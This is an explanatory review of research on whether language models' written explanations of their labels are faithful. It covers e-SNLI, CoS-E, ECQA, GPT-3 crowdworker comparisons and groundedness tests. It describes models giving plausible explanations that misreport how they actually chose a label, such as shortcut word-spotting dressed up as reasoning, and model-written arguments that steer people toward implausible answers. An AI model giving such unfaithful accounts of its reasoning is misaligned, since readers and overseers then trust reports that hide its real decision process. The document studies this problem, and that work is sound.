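# Can large language models explain their own classification decisions, and what do human acceptability filters add?

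## What would make a model's explanation of a label trustworthy?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. People use such models to classify text by giving each input one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A free-text explanation states in one or more ordinary sentences why an input has a given label. When a model writes one about its own answer, it is called a self-explanation.

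The main alternative to a free-text explanation is an extractive one, which marks the input words that supposedly matter most. An extractive explanation can't include facts that are missing from the input. In *WT5?!* (2020), Narang, Roberts and colleagues gave the example of a city government that denied protesters a permit "because they feared violence". The word "they" refers to the government because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, which the sentence doesn't say. A free-text explanation can state that fact, but because it isn't limited to words from the input, it can also be false, or true but unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

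### Two tasks and their human explanations

Two tasks recur throughout this research. One is CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge that Talmor, Herzig and colleagues introduced in *CommonsenseQA* (2018). They started from ConceptNet, a database of concepts and the relations between them. A crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks online) saw one concept, such as "river", and three others that stand in the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The worker then wrote three questions, each with only one of those three as its answer, and added two more wrong options to every question. Other workers checked the results, and 12,247 questions were kept. In one, the question is where a frisbee in play is likely to be, and the options are "outside", "park", "roof", "tree" and "air". The gold label, the answer the dataset records as correct, is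 "air". A frisbee could be in any of the five places, so a good explanation has to deal with "park" as well as "air".

The other task is natural language inference (NLI). Given two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, the model decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains 570,152 such pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label, and the gold label was the one that at least three of the five people agreed on. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs. For example, all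 five chose contradiction for the premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping".

Researchers later collected human explanations for both datasets. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) did this for SNLI. Crowdworkers saw the two sentences and the label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and then wrote a sentence using at least half of those words. For an adult who holds a stick in the premise and walks away empty-handed in the hypothesis, one worker wrote: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Some workers just put the two sentences into a template ("just because … doesn't mean …"), and the researchers sent those explanations, 11% of the total, back for rewriting. When the researchers graded a random thousand explanations by hand, they found an error rate of 9.62%. The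 rate was about twice that on entailment pairs, where the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise and leaves little to explain.

CommonsenseQA has two sets of explanations. For CoS-E, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019, *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*) showed one crowdworker per question the options and the correct answer, and asked why that answer was the most appropriate. The explanation for the frisbee question is "A frisbee floats on air", which doesn't rule out the park. Others are worse. For a question about what a little girl thought boys had (answer: "cooties"), Narang and colleagues found the explanation "american horror comedy film directed".

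Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021) tried to collect better explanations in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (ECQA). Annotators from a private firm wrote down facts supporting the right answer and facts against each wrong one, then joined them into a paragraph. For the frisbee question, they wrote that a frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time, whether or not it is in play, but ends up in a tree or on a roof only after play. ECQA explanations average about 50 words, compared with 7 for CoS-E. Three judges compared the two sets on a hundred questions and preferred ECQA overall 92% of the time.

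The annotators for all three sets knew the right answer before writing their explanations. The sets therefore contain people's justifications of those answers, both good and bad, and none of them explains a model's decision. A model that learns to imitate them learns how people justify labels, which is a different skill from describing its own workings.

### Who decides, and when

The first systems learned to explain by training on thousands of these human explanations. Few-shot prompting needs far fewer. The experimenter gives the model a handful of worked examples followed by a new case, and the model continues the text. Its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, a 2020 model with about 175 billion weights, between 8 and 24 examples per prompt, each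 with an input, its gold label and an explanation. One prompt ended with a description of a dog carrying something through the snow, the hypothesis that the dog is asleep in its dog house, the label "false" and the word "why?". GPT-3 continued, "A dog cannot carry something while asleep." It generated explanations by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step.

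In that prompt the label was already there. Whether it is, and where it stands, determines what an explanation can possibly be an explanation of. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the model's label, *e* for the explanation and *y\** for the gold label. There are three arrangements:

- Explain then predict: the model generates *e* from *x*, then *y* from *x* and *e*. The probability of the whole output is P(*e* | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *e*).
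- Predict then explain: the model generates *y* from *x*, then *e* from *x* and *y*, with probability P(*y* | *x*) · P(*e* | *x*, *y*).
- Explain a supplied label: the experimenter provides *y\** and the model generates only *e*, with probability P(*e* | *x*, *y\**).

A language model generates each token based only on the tokens before it, so under predict-then-explain, the explanation cannot affect the label. Ye and Durrett (2022) make this point about greedy decoding in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, but note that explanations in the worked examples can still shift the model's predictions. Rajani and colleagues called predict-then-explain "rationalization" and explain-then-predict "reasoning".

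Under explain-then-predict, the explanation can influence the answer, and there is evidence that it sometimes does. When Rajani and colleagues gave a classifier explanations that a language model had written without seeing the answer, accuracy on their CommonsenseQA development questions rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. Camburu and colleagues built a pair of networks in which the second received only the explanation, without either of the original sentences, so the label depended on the explanation alone. Accuracy was about two points lower (81.7% against 84.0%). Even then, the output didn't show why the first network had written that explanation rather than another. A single prompted model offers even less assurance, because it still has access to the input after writing the explanation and may answer from that alone.

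An experiment that supplies the gold label doesn't test how a model explains its own decision. Only explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain do that. Wiegreffe and colleagues supplied gold labels because, in pilot studies, they found it hard not to mark an explanation down when they disagreed with the label it supported. Discarding the wrong predictions would have solved that problem but left an unrepresentative and probably flattering sample. Their control is sound for measuring how well a model justifies a label, but it doesn't measure how the model classifies. They found that GPT-3 could give competitive explanations of gold labels for inputs it had classified wrongly, so a good explanation of a label doesn't show that the model would have chosen it.

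### Five properties and one sleeping man

People call an explanation "good" for several different reasons, and much of the confusion in this area comes from running them together.

Factuality is whether the explanation's statements are true of the world. Groundedness is whether the explanation agrees with the input text. Ye and Durrett call this "factuality", which can mislead readers. Label support is whether the explanation gives a reason for the label. Ye and Durrett test a stricter form, which they call consistency, where the explanation must entail the prediction in a human reader's judgment. An explanation can support a label without entailing it. For example, Camburu and colleagues observe that "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why a woman being in the park entails a person being there and why it contradicts there being no person there. The statement can help support either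 label, depending on the sentence pair, but entails neither on its own.

Acceptability is a person's overall yes-or-no verdict on an explanation, given the input and the label. People differ, so studies usually report Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement among raters to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

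Faithfulness is whether the explanation reports what in fact determined the model's answer.

In one example, the premise is that a man inspects a uniform, and the hypothesis is that he is sleeping. The table gives five possible explanations of the label "contradiction", all invented for illustration.

| Explanation | True of the world? | Agrees with the input? | Supports the label? | Likely verdict |
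|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man cannot inspect a uniform while he is asleep. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| The man is driving, and nobody can drive while asleep. | Yes, as to driving | No, the premise has no driving | Yes | Reject |
| Nobody in East Asia ever sleeps, so the man is awake. | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Soldiers often wear uniforms. | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| The hypothesis contains the word "sleeping". | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |

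The table has no column for faithfulness because faithfulness depends on how the model chose the label, which the table doesn't show. Suppose a model learned a crude rule in training, to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping". Here the rule gives the right label. When asked why it chose that label, the model writes the sentence in the top row. That sentence is true, agrees with the premise, and supports the label, and a reader would accept it. But it is unfaithful, because the model never used the premise to decide. If the premise were "A man lies in bed with his eyes closed", the model would still answer "contradiction". The faithful explanation is in the bottom row, and most readers would reject it.

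The rule is more plausible than it looks. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67% of the test set correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label, because the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording. A worker who needs a false caption quickly can write that somebody is asleep, which contradicts almost any activity, so "sleeping" became a clue for contradiction, along with "nobody" and "never". No single word is frequent enough to improve a model's accuracy much, so a real model would rely on many such clues at once.

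The clues are still present. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest hypothesis-only signs of contradiction in SNLI. Having language models write the data does not seem to help. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on human-written SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses that GPT-4 had written.

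A correct explanation is still some evidence that the model processed the premise, because shortcuts that produce correct labels mostly do not produce correct explanations. Camburu and colleagues trained two networks on the hypothesis alone, one to predict the label and one to write the explanation. On the same hundred test pairs, the label was right 66 times and the explanation about 7 times. A correct explanation is weaker evidence about how the model chose the label, since a model that predicts first can pick the label from one word and then use the whole premise to write a plausible reason.

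### Plausible is not faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only plausibility, because a person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Gold labels cannot measure faithfulness either, since they encode what the model should do, and a faithful explanation of a wrong answer is as valuable as one of a right answer. In the worst case they describe, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

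They also warn that an explanation's usefulness doesn't prove that it describes the model accurately. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because sensible-looking highlights would coincide with correct answers, even though every highlight would misdescribe the model.

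Faithfulness can be a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it will depart from the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore regard strict faithfulness as a "unicorn" and propose judging whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model and kind of input. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, still divide the evaluation of explanations into plausibility and faithfulness.

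Whether a reader should trust a model depends on what the reader is trusting it to do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) calls this the contract, and counts a model as trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is a person's attitude and trustworthiness is a property of the model, so either can exist without the other. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, which can be tested by imagining that someone changed the model's ability to keep the contract and asking whether the trust would change too. The paper's example is a user who trusts a system because of its polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often come together, since both cost money, but this user's trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, because it would continue if the model got worse.

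Fluent prose can create unwarranted trust, just as an interface can. Suppose the contract is that the model compares the premise with the hypothesis before it answers, and a reader believes this because of the sentence about inspecting a uniform while asleep. If the word-spotting model were replaced by one that does make the comparison and writes the same sentence, faithfulness would change, but factuality, groundedness, label support, acceptability and the reader's trust would not. By the causal test, then, the trust is unwarranted with both models, although only the word-spotting model breaks the contract. Trust would be warranted if it depended on evidence that differs between the two models, such as their answers when the premise changes. The tests of faithfulness discussed later look for such evidence.

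The question is more open under a looser contract, such as one that requires only that the label be correct. If a model's explanations reliably got worse when its labels were wrong, a reader who relied on the explanations could have warranted trust in the labels without knowing how the model chose them. Whether explanations do get worse in this way has to be tested by experiment.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues add that trust requires risk, meaning that the person must depend on the model and stand to lose something if it fails. CommonsenseQA and SNLI involve no such risk. Nobody needs a model to work out that a man inspecting a uniform is awake, and nothing bad happens if the model gets it wrong. Asking raters whether they trust a model on these tasks therefore measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, though their ratings can still show which explanations people find acceptable when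 they already know the answer.

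## How do crowdworkers rate model explanations against human-written ones?

Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 explain test items from CommonsenseQA and SNLI, then asked crowdworkers whether they preferred GPT-3's explanations or the human-written ones in CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI. They used the Davinci version of GPT-3 as of summer 2021, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions.

For each task, the researchers drew 250 test items at random. For every test item, they also drew a new random set of worked examples from a pool of 115 training items with explanations. GPT-3's output depends a good deal on which examples it gets and in what order, and drawing a new set each time averages over that variation. A prompt held 8, 16 or 24 examples for CommonsenseQA, but no more than 16 when the explanations came from ECQA, because those are long and GPT-3's input was limited to about 2,000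 tokens. For SNLI it held 12, 18 or 24, so that the three labels appeared equally often. GPT-3 then wrote one greedily decoded explanation of each item's gold label.

Three workers judged each pair. They saw the item, the gold label and the two explanations, and either picked the one that better explained the label or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. They were instructed to treat the label as correct even if they disagreed with it, and to ignore minor grammar and spelling mistakes. For CommonsenseQA, they did not see the other four answer options.

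Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the comparison twice. In the first round, GPT-3's worked examples used explanations from the same dataset that its own explanations were compared with. In the second, they used new explanations that the researchers had written for the same 115 items. Each row below covers 750 votes.

| Human-written set | Who wrote GPT-3's examples | Preferred the human one | Tie | Preferred GPT-3 | Alpha |
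|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowdworkers | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 0.5 |
| ECQA | The dataset's annotators | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% | 0.2 |
| e-SNLI | Crowdworkers | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% | 0.3 |
| CoS-E | The researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% | 0.5 |
| ECQA | The researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 0.4 |
| e-SNLI | The researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% | 0.2 |

When GPT-3 was prompted with examples from the datasets, crowdworkers preferred its explanations to those in CoS-E but clearly preferred the human-written ones in ECQA and e-SNLI. When it was prompted with the researchers' own examples, its explanations beat CoS-E's by a wide margin, tied with ECQA's and still trailed e-SNLI's.

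The paper's own summary of the second round is more generous, counting GPT-3's explanation as at least as good as the human one more than half the time on all three datasets. The e-SNLI figure is 50.4%, which counts ties in GPT-3's favor, including any where the worker thought both explanations were bad. With 250 items, a share near one half has a sampling error of two or three percentage points, so chance could explain both the 0.4-point margin above half on e-SNLI and GPT-3's lead of about one point over ECQA.

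Agreement was also low. An alpha of 0.2 means that the three workers often split over the same pair, and noise in the votes pulls any comparison towards an even result. The true difference in quality on e-SNLI could therefore be larger than 49.6% against 40.7% suggests. The reported alphas are probably inflated, because Wiegreffe and colleagues discarded and replaced the work of anyone whose removal substantially raised agreement. Only eight people cast the 750 votes in the second e-SNLI comparison.

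### CoS-E is easy to beat

The 78.9% against CoS-E is the most striking number in the table but the least informative, because CoS-E's human explanations are poor. Narang and colleagues had already measured this. They showed five crowdworkers an item, its label and its human explanation, and asked whether the explanation supported the label. An explanation passed if most of the five said it did. In a sample of a hundred items from each dataset, 78% of the e-SNLI explanations passed, compared with 16% of the CoS-E explanations. For example, the CoS-E explanation for a question about what you fill with ink to print (answer: "printer") is "health complications".

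In a typical comparison, the question asks for the result of applying for a job, and the answer is "being employed". The CoS-E explanation is "being employed applying for job", while GPT-3's is "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." All three workers understandably preferred GPT-3's, but it only joins the question to the answer and adds that the outcome is positive. The ECQA explanation does mention the interview that comes between applying and being hired, but two of the three workers preferred GPT-3's to that as well.

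Crowdworkers' preference for GPT-3's explanations over those in CoS-E shows that GPT-3 could write a grammatical sentence on the right subject. This was useful to know in 2021, because researchers were still training models on CoS-E, but it is weak evidence of whether a model explains as well as a person who makes an effort. Comparisons with the explanations in ECQA and e-SNLI are better tests of that.

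### Better examples, better explanations

GPT-3, the test items and the decoding stayed the same between the two rounds, so the change in the results must come mostly from the examples in the prompt. Some of it may be due to different workers judging the two rounds. Wiegreffe and colleagues also compared the two kinds of prompt directly by showing workers two GPT-3 explanations of the same item, one from each kind.

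| Dataset | Preferred the researchers' examples | Preferred the dataset's examples | Tie | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 79.6% | 6.9% | 13.5% | 0.2 |
| ECQA | 74.7% | 15.9% | 9.5% | 0.3 |
| e-SNLI | 42.4% | 30.8% | 26.8% | 0.5 |

GPT-3 copied the faults of its examples as well as their format. Given CoS-E explanations as examples, it reproduced "rivers flow trough valleys", a misspelled phrase that recurs in that dataset.

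In one SNLI training pair, a person on a horse jumps over a broken-down aeroplane, the hypothesis is that the person is training the horse for a competition, and the label is neutral. The e-SNLI worker wrote "the person is not necessarily training his horse", which only restates the label. The researchers instead gave a reason for the label, writing that jumping an obstacle could be part of training but that the rider might also be doing it for pleasure. A model that continues this pattern will tend to give a reason too.

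The second round compares GPT-3's explanations, modeled on 115 that language researchers wrote with care, with those of crowdworkers who wrote thousands for small sums. Some of GPT-3's gain is therefore due to the researchers' writing. The study can't show how much, because it didn't include the researchers' own explanations of the test items in the comparison. The practical finding is that rewriting 115 explanations was enough to make people like GPT-3's explanations clearly better.

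### Seven questions about each explanation

A worker's preference for one explanation over another doesn't show what they liked about it, so Wiegreffe and colleagues also had workers rate explanations one at a time on seven attributes. These ratings covered the human explanations from all three datasets and the explanations GPT-3 generated when prompted with the researchers' examples, again with 250 items per source and three workers per item.

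The order of the questions matters for reading the results. Workers first saw the explanation alone, without the item it was meant to explain, and answered two questions:

1. How factual is the statement? They could answer "generally false", "sometimes or partially true" or "generally true", or say that they needed more information to judge. This one question yields two scores. Generality is whether the worker could judge the sentence by itself at all, and factuality is the judgement, where there was one.
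2. Is it grammatical?

Those answers were then final, and the item and its gold label appeared, with up to three more questions:

3. Does the explanation provide facts, information or reasoning that the question and answer do not already state?
4. If so, is the new information relevant to justifying the answer? This is the score for label support.
5. If so, is there not enough of it, enough, or too much?

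Workers gave the seventh rating, whether the explanation was acceptable overall, in a separate run.

In the next table, a mean of 1 on a yes-or-no question indicates that every answer was yes, −1 that every answer was no, and 0 that answers were evenly split. For the amount of information, 0 is ideal, negative numbers indicate too little and positive numbers too much.

| Explanations | General | Factual | Grammatical | New information | Label support | Amount | Acceptable |
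|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| CoS-E | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| ECQA | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3, SNLI | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| e-SNLI | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

GPT-3's grammar was close to perfect, and most of its sentences made sense without the question, but their content was weaker. Its mean score for new information was 0.1, which means workers found something new in only a little over half of its explanations, compared with about 80% for ECQA. For example, when asked why a person's bladder is empty immediately after peeing, GPT-3 answered, "After peeing, the bladder is empty." On SNLI, workers said that GPT-3's explanation supported the label slightly less than half the time.

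The label-support scores for the two tasks aren't comparable, though. On CommonsenseQA, workers answered the question about relevance only if they had said that the explanation contained something new, so a sentence like the one about the bladder was left out of the average instead of lowering it. That probably inflates GPT-3's average of 0.5. On SNLI, every worker answered the question, and GPT-3's average was −0.1.

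The statistical evidence is very strong for e-SNLI's lead over GPT-3 in label support and for ECQA's lead in new information. It is weaker for ECQA's lead in label support (0.7 against 0.5), which is significant only at the 0.1 level, a threshold most researchers would not accept. Workers agreed on whether a particular explanation contained new information only about as much as chance would predict (alpha was 0.09 for GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA, 0.00 for ECQA and −0.14 for e-SNLI). Averages over 250 items can still separate two sources when workers disagree about individual explanations, but you can conclude very little from a low score for one explanation.

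The gap between e-SNLI and GPT-3 explanations is much wider in the ratings of overall acceptability than in the head-to-head votes. Workers accepted e-SNLI explanations about 85% of the time and GPT-3's SNLI explanations about half the time, while the votes split 49.6% to 40.7%. Noise in the votes may be part of the reason. Another may be that a worker who finds both explanations acceptable still has to prefer one, and may choose based on small differences of style.

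The mismatch is reversed for ECQA, which drew with GPT-3 head-to-head but scored much lower on acceptability, at 0.1 against 0.5. ECQA's annotators had explained why each wrong option is wrong, which took up half of a typical explanation. The workers couldn't see those options, so they marked this material as too much information. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the options may have put ECQA at a disadvantage. Neither the draw nor the acceptability score therefore fairly compares GPT-3 with ECQA as its annotators designed it.

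### What the supplied label leaves out

Wiegreffe and colleagues supplied the gold label and also hid the other options because some CommonsenseQA questions have more than one defensible answer. Both measures kept workers' disagreement with an answer from affecting their ratings of its explanation.

In practice, users don't give the model the correct label. When GPT-3 chose the labels itself, it got 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA items and 46% of the SNLI items right, so about half of its explanations would have been for wrong labels. The head-to-head study included no such cases, so it can't show how people would have rated them or whether a weak explanation would have alerted them to the error.

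It also can't show whether an explanation changes what a reader believes about the answer, because the workers had instructions to hold that belief fixed. More recent work suggests that explanations do change beliefs. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions are, across 200 question-answer pairs. The ratings changed when people also saw a model-written argument for or against the answer. These arguments could steer people towards implausible answers, even on common sense, where people are supposed to be the experts.

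### When the model picks the label

In a study from about the same time, *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) had the model choose a label before explaining it (predict-then-explain). It wrote an answer, the word "because" and then an explanation. They used four datasets: e-SNLI, ECQA, ComVE (which of two sentences makes less sense) and SBIC (whether a social media post is offensive). They left out CoS-E because they considered it too noisy. They used an early version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and gave it 28 to 45 worked examples with explanations from the datasets.

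Crowdworkers rated 360 items per dataset, all of which the model had labelled correctly. On every dataset except ECQA, workers first had to choose the right label, as a check that they understood the task. They then judged whether the human explanation and the model's explanation each justified the label, answering "yes" (scored 100), "weak yes" (67), "weak no" (33) or "no" (0).

| Dataset | GPT-3 | Human-written |
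|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| ECQA | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| ComVE | 42.2 | 77.2 |
| SBIC | 72.7 | 79.8 |
| Average | 50.6 | 76.3 |

Crowdworkers rated human-written explanations above GPT-3's on every dataset, by about 26 points on average. This average understates the gap, because SBIC gives every inoffensive post the same stock explanation, which GPT-3 only had to repeat. On offensive posts, which need their own explanations, GPT-3 scored 52.6 and the human explanations 64.9. Keeping only correctly labelled items probably also raised GPT-3's scores.

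I think this result mostly agrees with Wiegreffe and colleagues' *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration*, although that paper drew attention for finding that crowdworkers often prefer GPT-3's explanations. Marasović and colleagues took their examples from the datasets, so their study should be compared with the first round of Wiegreffe and colleagues' study, where workers also favoured the human explanations on ECQA and e-SNLI by a wide margin. Outside CoS-E, GPT-3 came close to the human-written explanations only when researchers had written its examples.

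ECQA also came out further ahead here, possibly because Marasović and colleagues kept only the part of each ECQA explanation that supports the right answer. They cut the part that refutes the wrong answers, which workers might otherwise have marked down as stray arguments. This is the least reliable result, however, because the workers' agreement on GPT-3's ECQA explanations was close to chance (0.12 on Fleiss' kappa, which is read in the same way as alpha).

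The same study shows that the more accurate model doesn't always write better explanations. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with about 3 billion weights, chose the right ECQA answer more often than GPT-3 did (65.9% against 60.6%), but its explanations scored 34.2 to GPT-3's 45.1. Scores also varied by label. On e-SNLI, GPT-3's explanations scored 66.0 for "neutral" but 27.1 for "entailment". Human-written explanations also scored lower for entailment, but still reached 63.5.

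By 2020, a model with enough training could already earn higher ratings than humans for its e-SNLI explanations. Narang and colleagues trained T5, a Google model with 11 billion weights, on the full set of e-SNLI explanations. Crowdworkers judged 90% of its explanations good, compared with 78% of the human ones. This result counts against the view of Wiegreffe and colleagues that the human explanations are a reasonable upper bound on what a model trained on them could produce. One plausible reason is that a model trained on many explanations learns their common pattern and leaves out the careless exceptions. But the sample was only a hundred items, and workers judged only whether each explanation supported the label, so the model may simply have learned the safest template.

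### Newer models

All of these models are long obsolete. No study seems to have repeated the comparison with a 2025 or 2026 model, using the same datasets and having crowdworkers choose between the model's explanation and the human one, though the literature is so large that such a study could easily go unnoticed. The studies that compare recent models with human writers measure something else.

The closest comparison is in *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), where the task is to explain how a picture could lead to an unusual outcome. On a five-point scale of specificity, human explanations averaged 2.29, model-written ones 3.46, and human explanations revised by GPT-4o 3.63. About 30% of the human explanations got the lowest score, compared with 0.3% of the model's. The paper also describes the human explanations as more diverse and the model's as relatively narrow. Specificity was a weak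 point of GPT-3, so this is a real change. But a specific explanation can still be wrong, and the scale doesn't measure whether people would accept it.

Several other studies test whether an explanation helps a second model to classify, a measure that doesn't depend on human taste. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), crowdsourced explanations helped both people and models more than generated ones did. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (2023) found ChatGPT's explanations on a par with the best ones from ECQA.

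Results from 2025 are mixed. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) gave classifiers explanations of e-SNLI items. GPT-4o's explanations raised accuracy by 17 to 19 percentage points over no explanation, but human explanations raised it by a further 10 to 12, and explanations from three openly available models did worse than GPT-4o's. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) put explanations into the worked examples for several Claude models, and model-written explanations generally gave better results than human-written ones.

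I don't think the e-SNLI result proves that people still explain better. The e-SNLI workers knew the label when they wrote, and many of their sentences nearly state it. That helps a classifier a lot, but it doesn't make the sentences good explanations.

Much of the evaluation of explanations now compares models with one another. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) scored answers to reasoning questions on twelve attributes to find out which ones predict people's preferences, and every answer in their data came from a model. This is somewhat reasonable, since crowdworkers often wrote their explanations in a hurry and these were easy to match, but it leaves out the comparison with careful experts. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) made that comparison with people who were learning a strategy. Language models rated the model-written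 explanations highly, but these gave learners no advantage over working alone, while short expert-written ones helped the learners who had started out stronger.

I suspect crowdworkers would prefer a current model's explanations to the human-written ones in e-SNLI and ECQA by a comfortable margin in head-to-head comparisons, given how much of GPT-3's deficit came from failing to say anything new. Testing this would be cheap, since Wiegreffe and colleagues paid 12 cents a judgement, and the 750 judgements in each of their comparisons cost $90 in wages.

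## Are the explanations factual, and do they support the label?

Commonsense explanations are hard to verify, and Wiegreffe and colleagues could only collect crowdworkers' opinions on whether they were true. It is easier to check whether an explanation agrees with the input text. Ye and Durrett (2022) measured this agreement, which they call groundedness, along with consistency, their strict measure of whether an explanation supports the label. The models in their study chose their own answers, so the results also cover explanations of wrong answers.

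They tested OPT, Meta's openly available counterpart to GPT-3, and three OpenAI models: the original GPT-3; InstructGPT (text-davinci-001), trained to follow instructions; and text-davinci-002. OpenAI had not published what it changed between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002.

Each model answered 250 questions on each of three tasks. For a synthetic task, Ye and Durrett generated short texts from a template. In one text, Tiffany calls Nicholas, a musician, and Matthew calls Richard, a governor. Megan supervises Adam, a governor, and Robert supervises Elizabeth, a musician. The text gives each of these eight facts in its own sentence, in shuffled order, and the question is "Who calls a governor?" Two people call somebody and two people are governors, so reaching "Matthew" requires combining two sentences.

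The second task was an adversarial version of HotpotQA. Each question needs facts from two paragraphs, and two decoy paragraphs contain similar but misleading facts. Ye and Durrett chose the questions so that half were ones InstructGPT had answered correctly without explanations. The third task was NLI, with examples from e-SNLI.

Asking for explanations didn't reliably improve the answers. Each cell below gives accuracy with no explanations in the prompt, then with explain-then-predict, then with predict-then-explain.

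| Model | Synthetic | HotpotQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 / 29.6 / 40.2 | 49.7 / 52.6 / 43.3 | 44.0 / 39.3 / 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5 / 47.1 / 51.3 | 49.1 / 54.1 / 48.7 | 43.3 / 40.4 / 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 / 58.5 / 53.6 | 53.2 / 58.2 / 51.5 | 56.8 / 41.8 / 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 / 86.9 / 81.1 | 77.7 / 82.4 / 77.2 | 69.1 / 75.6 / 69.4 |

When the models explained before answering, only text-davinci-002 became more accurate on all three tasks, by about 5 to 15 points. InstructGPT's accuracy fell by 15 points on e-SNLI. These figures are averages over three to five sets of worked examples, and accuracy often varied by several points between sets, so the smaller differences mean little.

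### Consistent with the answer, at odds with the text

When asked who calls a governor, one model answered, "Tiffany, because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas." The explanation is consistent, because Tiffany would be the right answer if both statements were true, but it is ungrounded, since Nicholas is a musician in the text.

InstructGPT's response to a HotpotQA question has the opposite fault. The question was whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. InstructGPT explained first, giving Atzerodt's birth date as June 12, 1835 and Johnson's as December 29, 1808, which both match the supplied text. It then answered "George Atzerodt", although these dates show that Johnson was older.

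On the synthetic task, a program checked every explanation. It counted an explanation as grounded if both of its statements appeared word for word in the text. It counted an explanation as consistent if the statements fitted together, used the verb and profession from the question, and named the model's answer. Ye and Durrett judged InstructGPT's explanations on the other two tasks by hand. They did not judge groundedness on e-SNLI, because explanations there often depend on everyday knowledge that isn't in the premise or hypothesis.

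| Model and task | Order | Correct answer | Grounded | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, synthetic | Explain first | 30.0% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| OPT, synthetic | Predict first | 39.6% | 64.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-3, synthetic | Explain first | 46.8% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-3, synthetic | Predict first | 52.4% | 52.4% | 83.2% |
| InstructGPT, synthetic | Explain first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| InstructGPT, synthetic | Predict first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
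| text-davinci-002, synthetic | Explain first | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |
| text-davinci-002, synthetic | Predict first | 81.6% | 83.2% | 96.4% |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | Explain first | 62.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | Predict first | 54.0% | 69.2% | 82.0% |
| InstructGPT, e-SNLI | Predict first | 62.0% | – | 98.8% |

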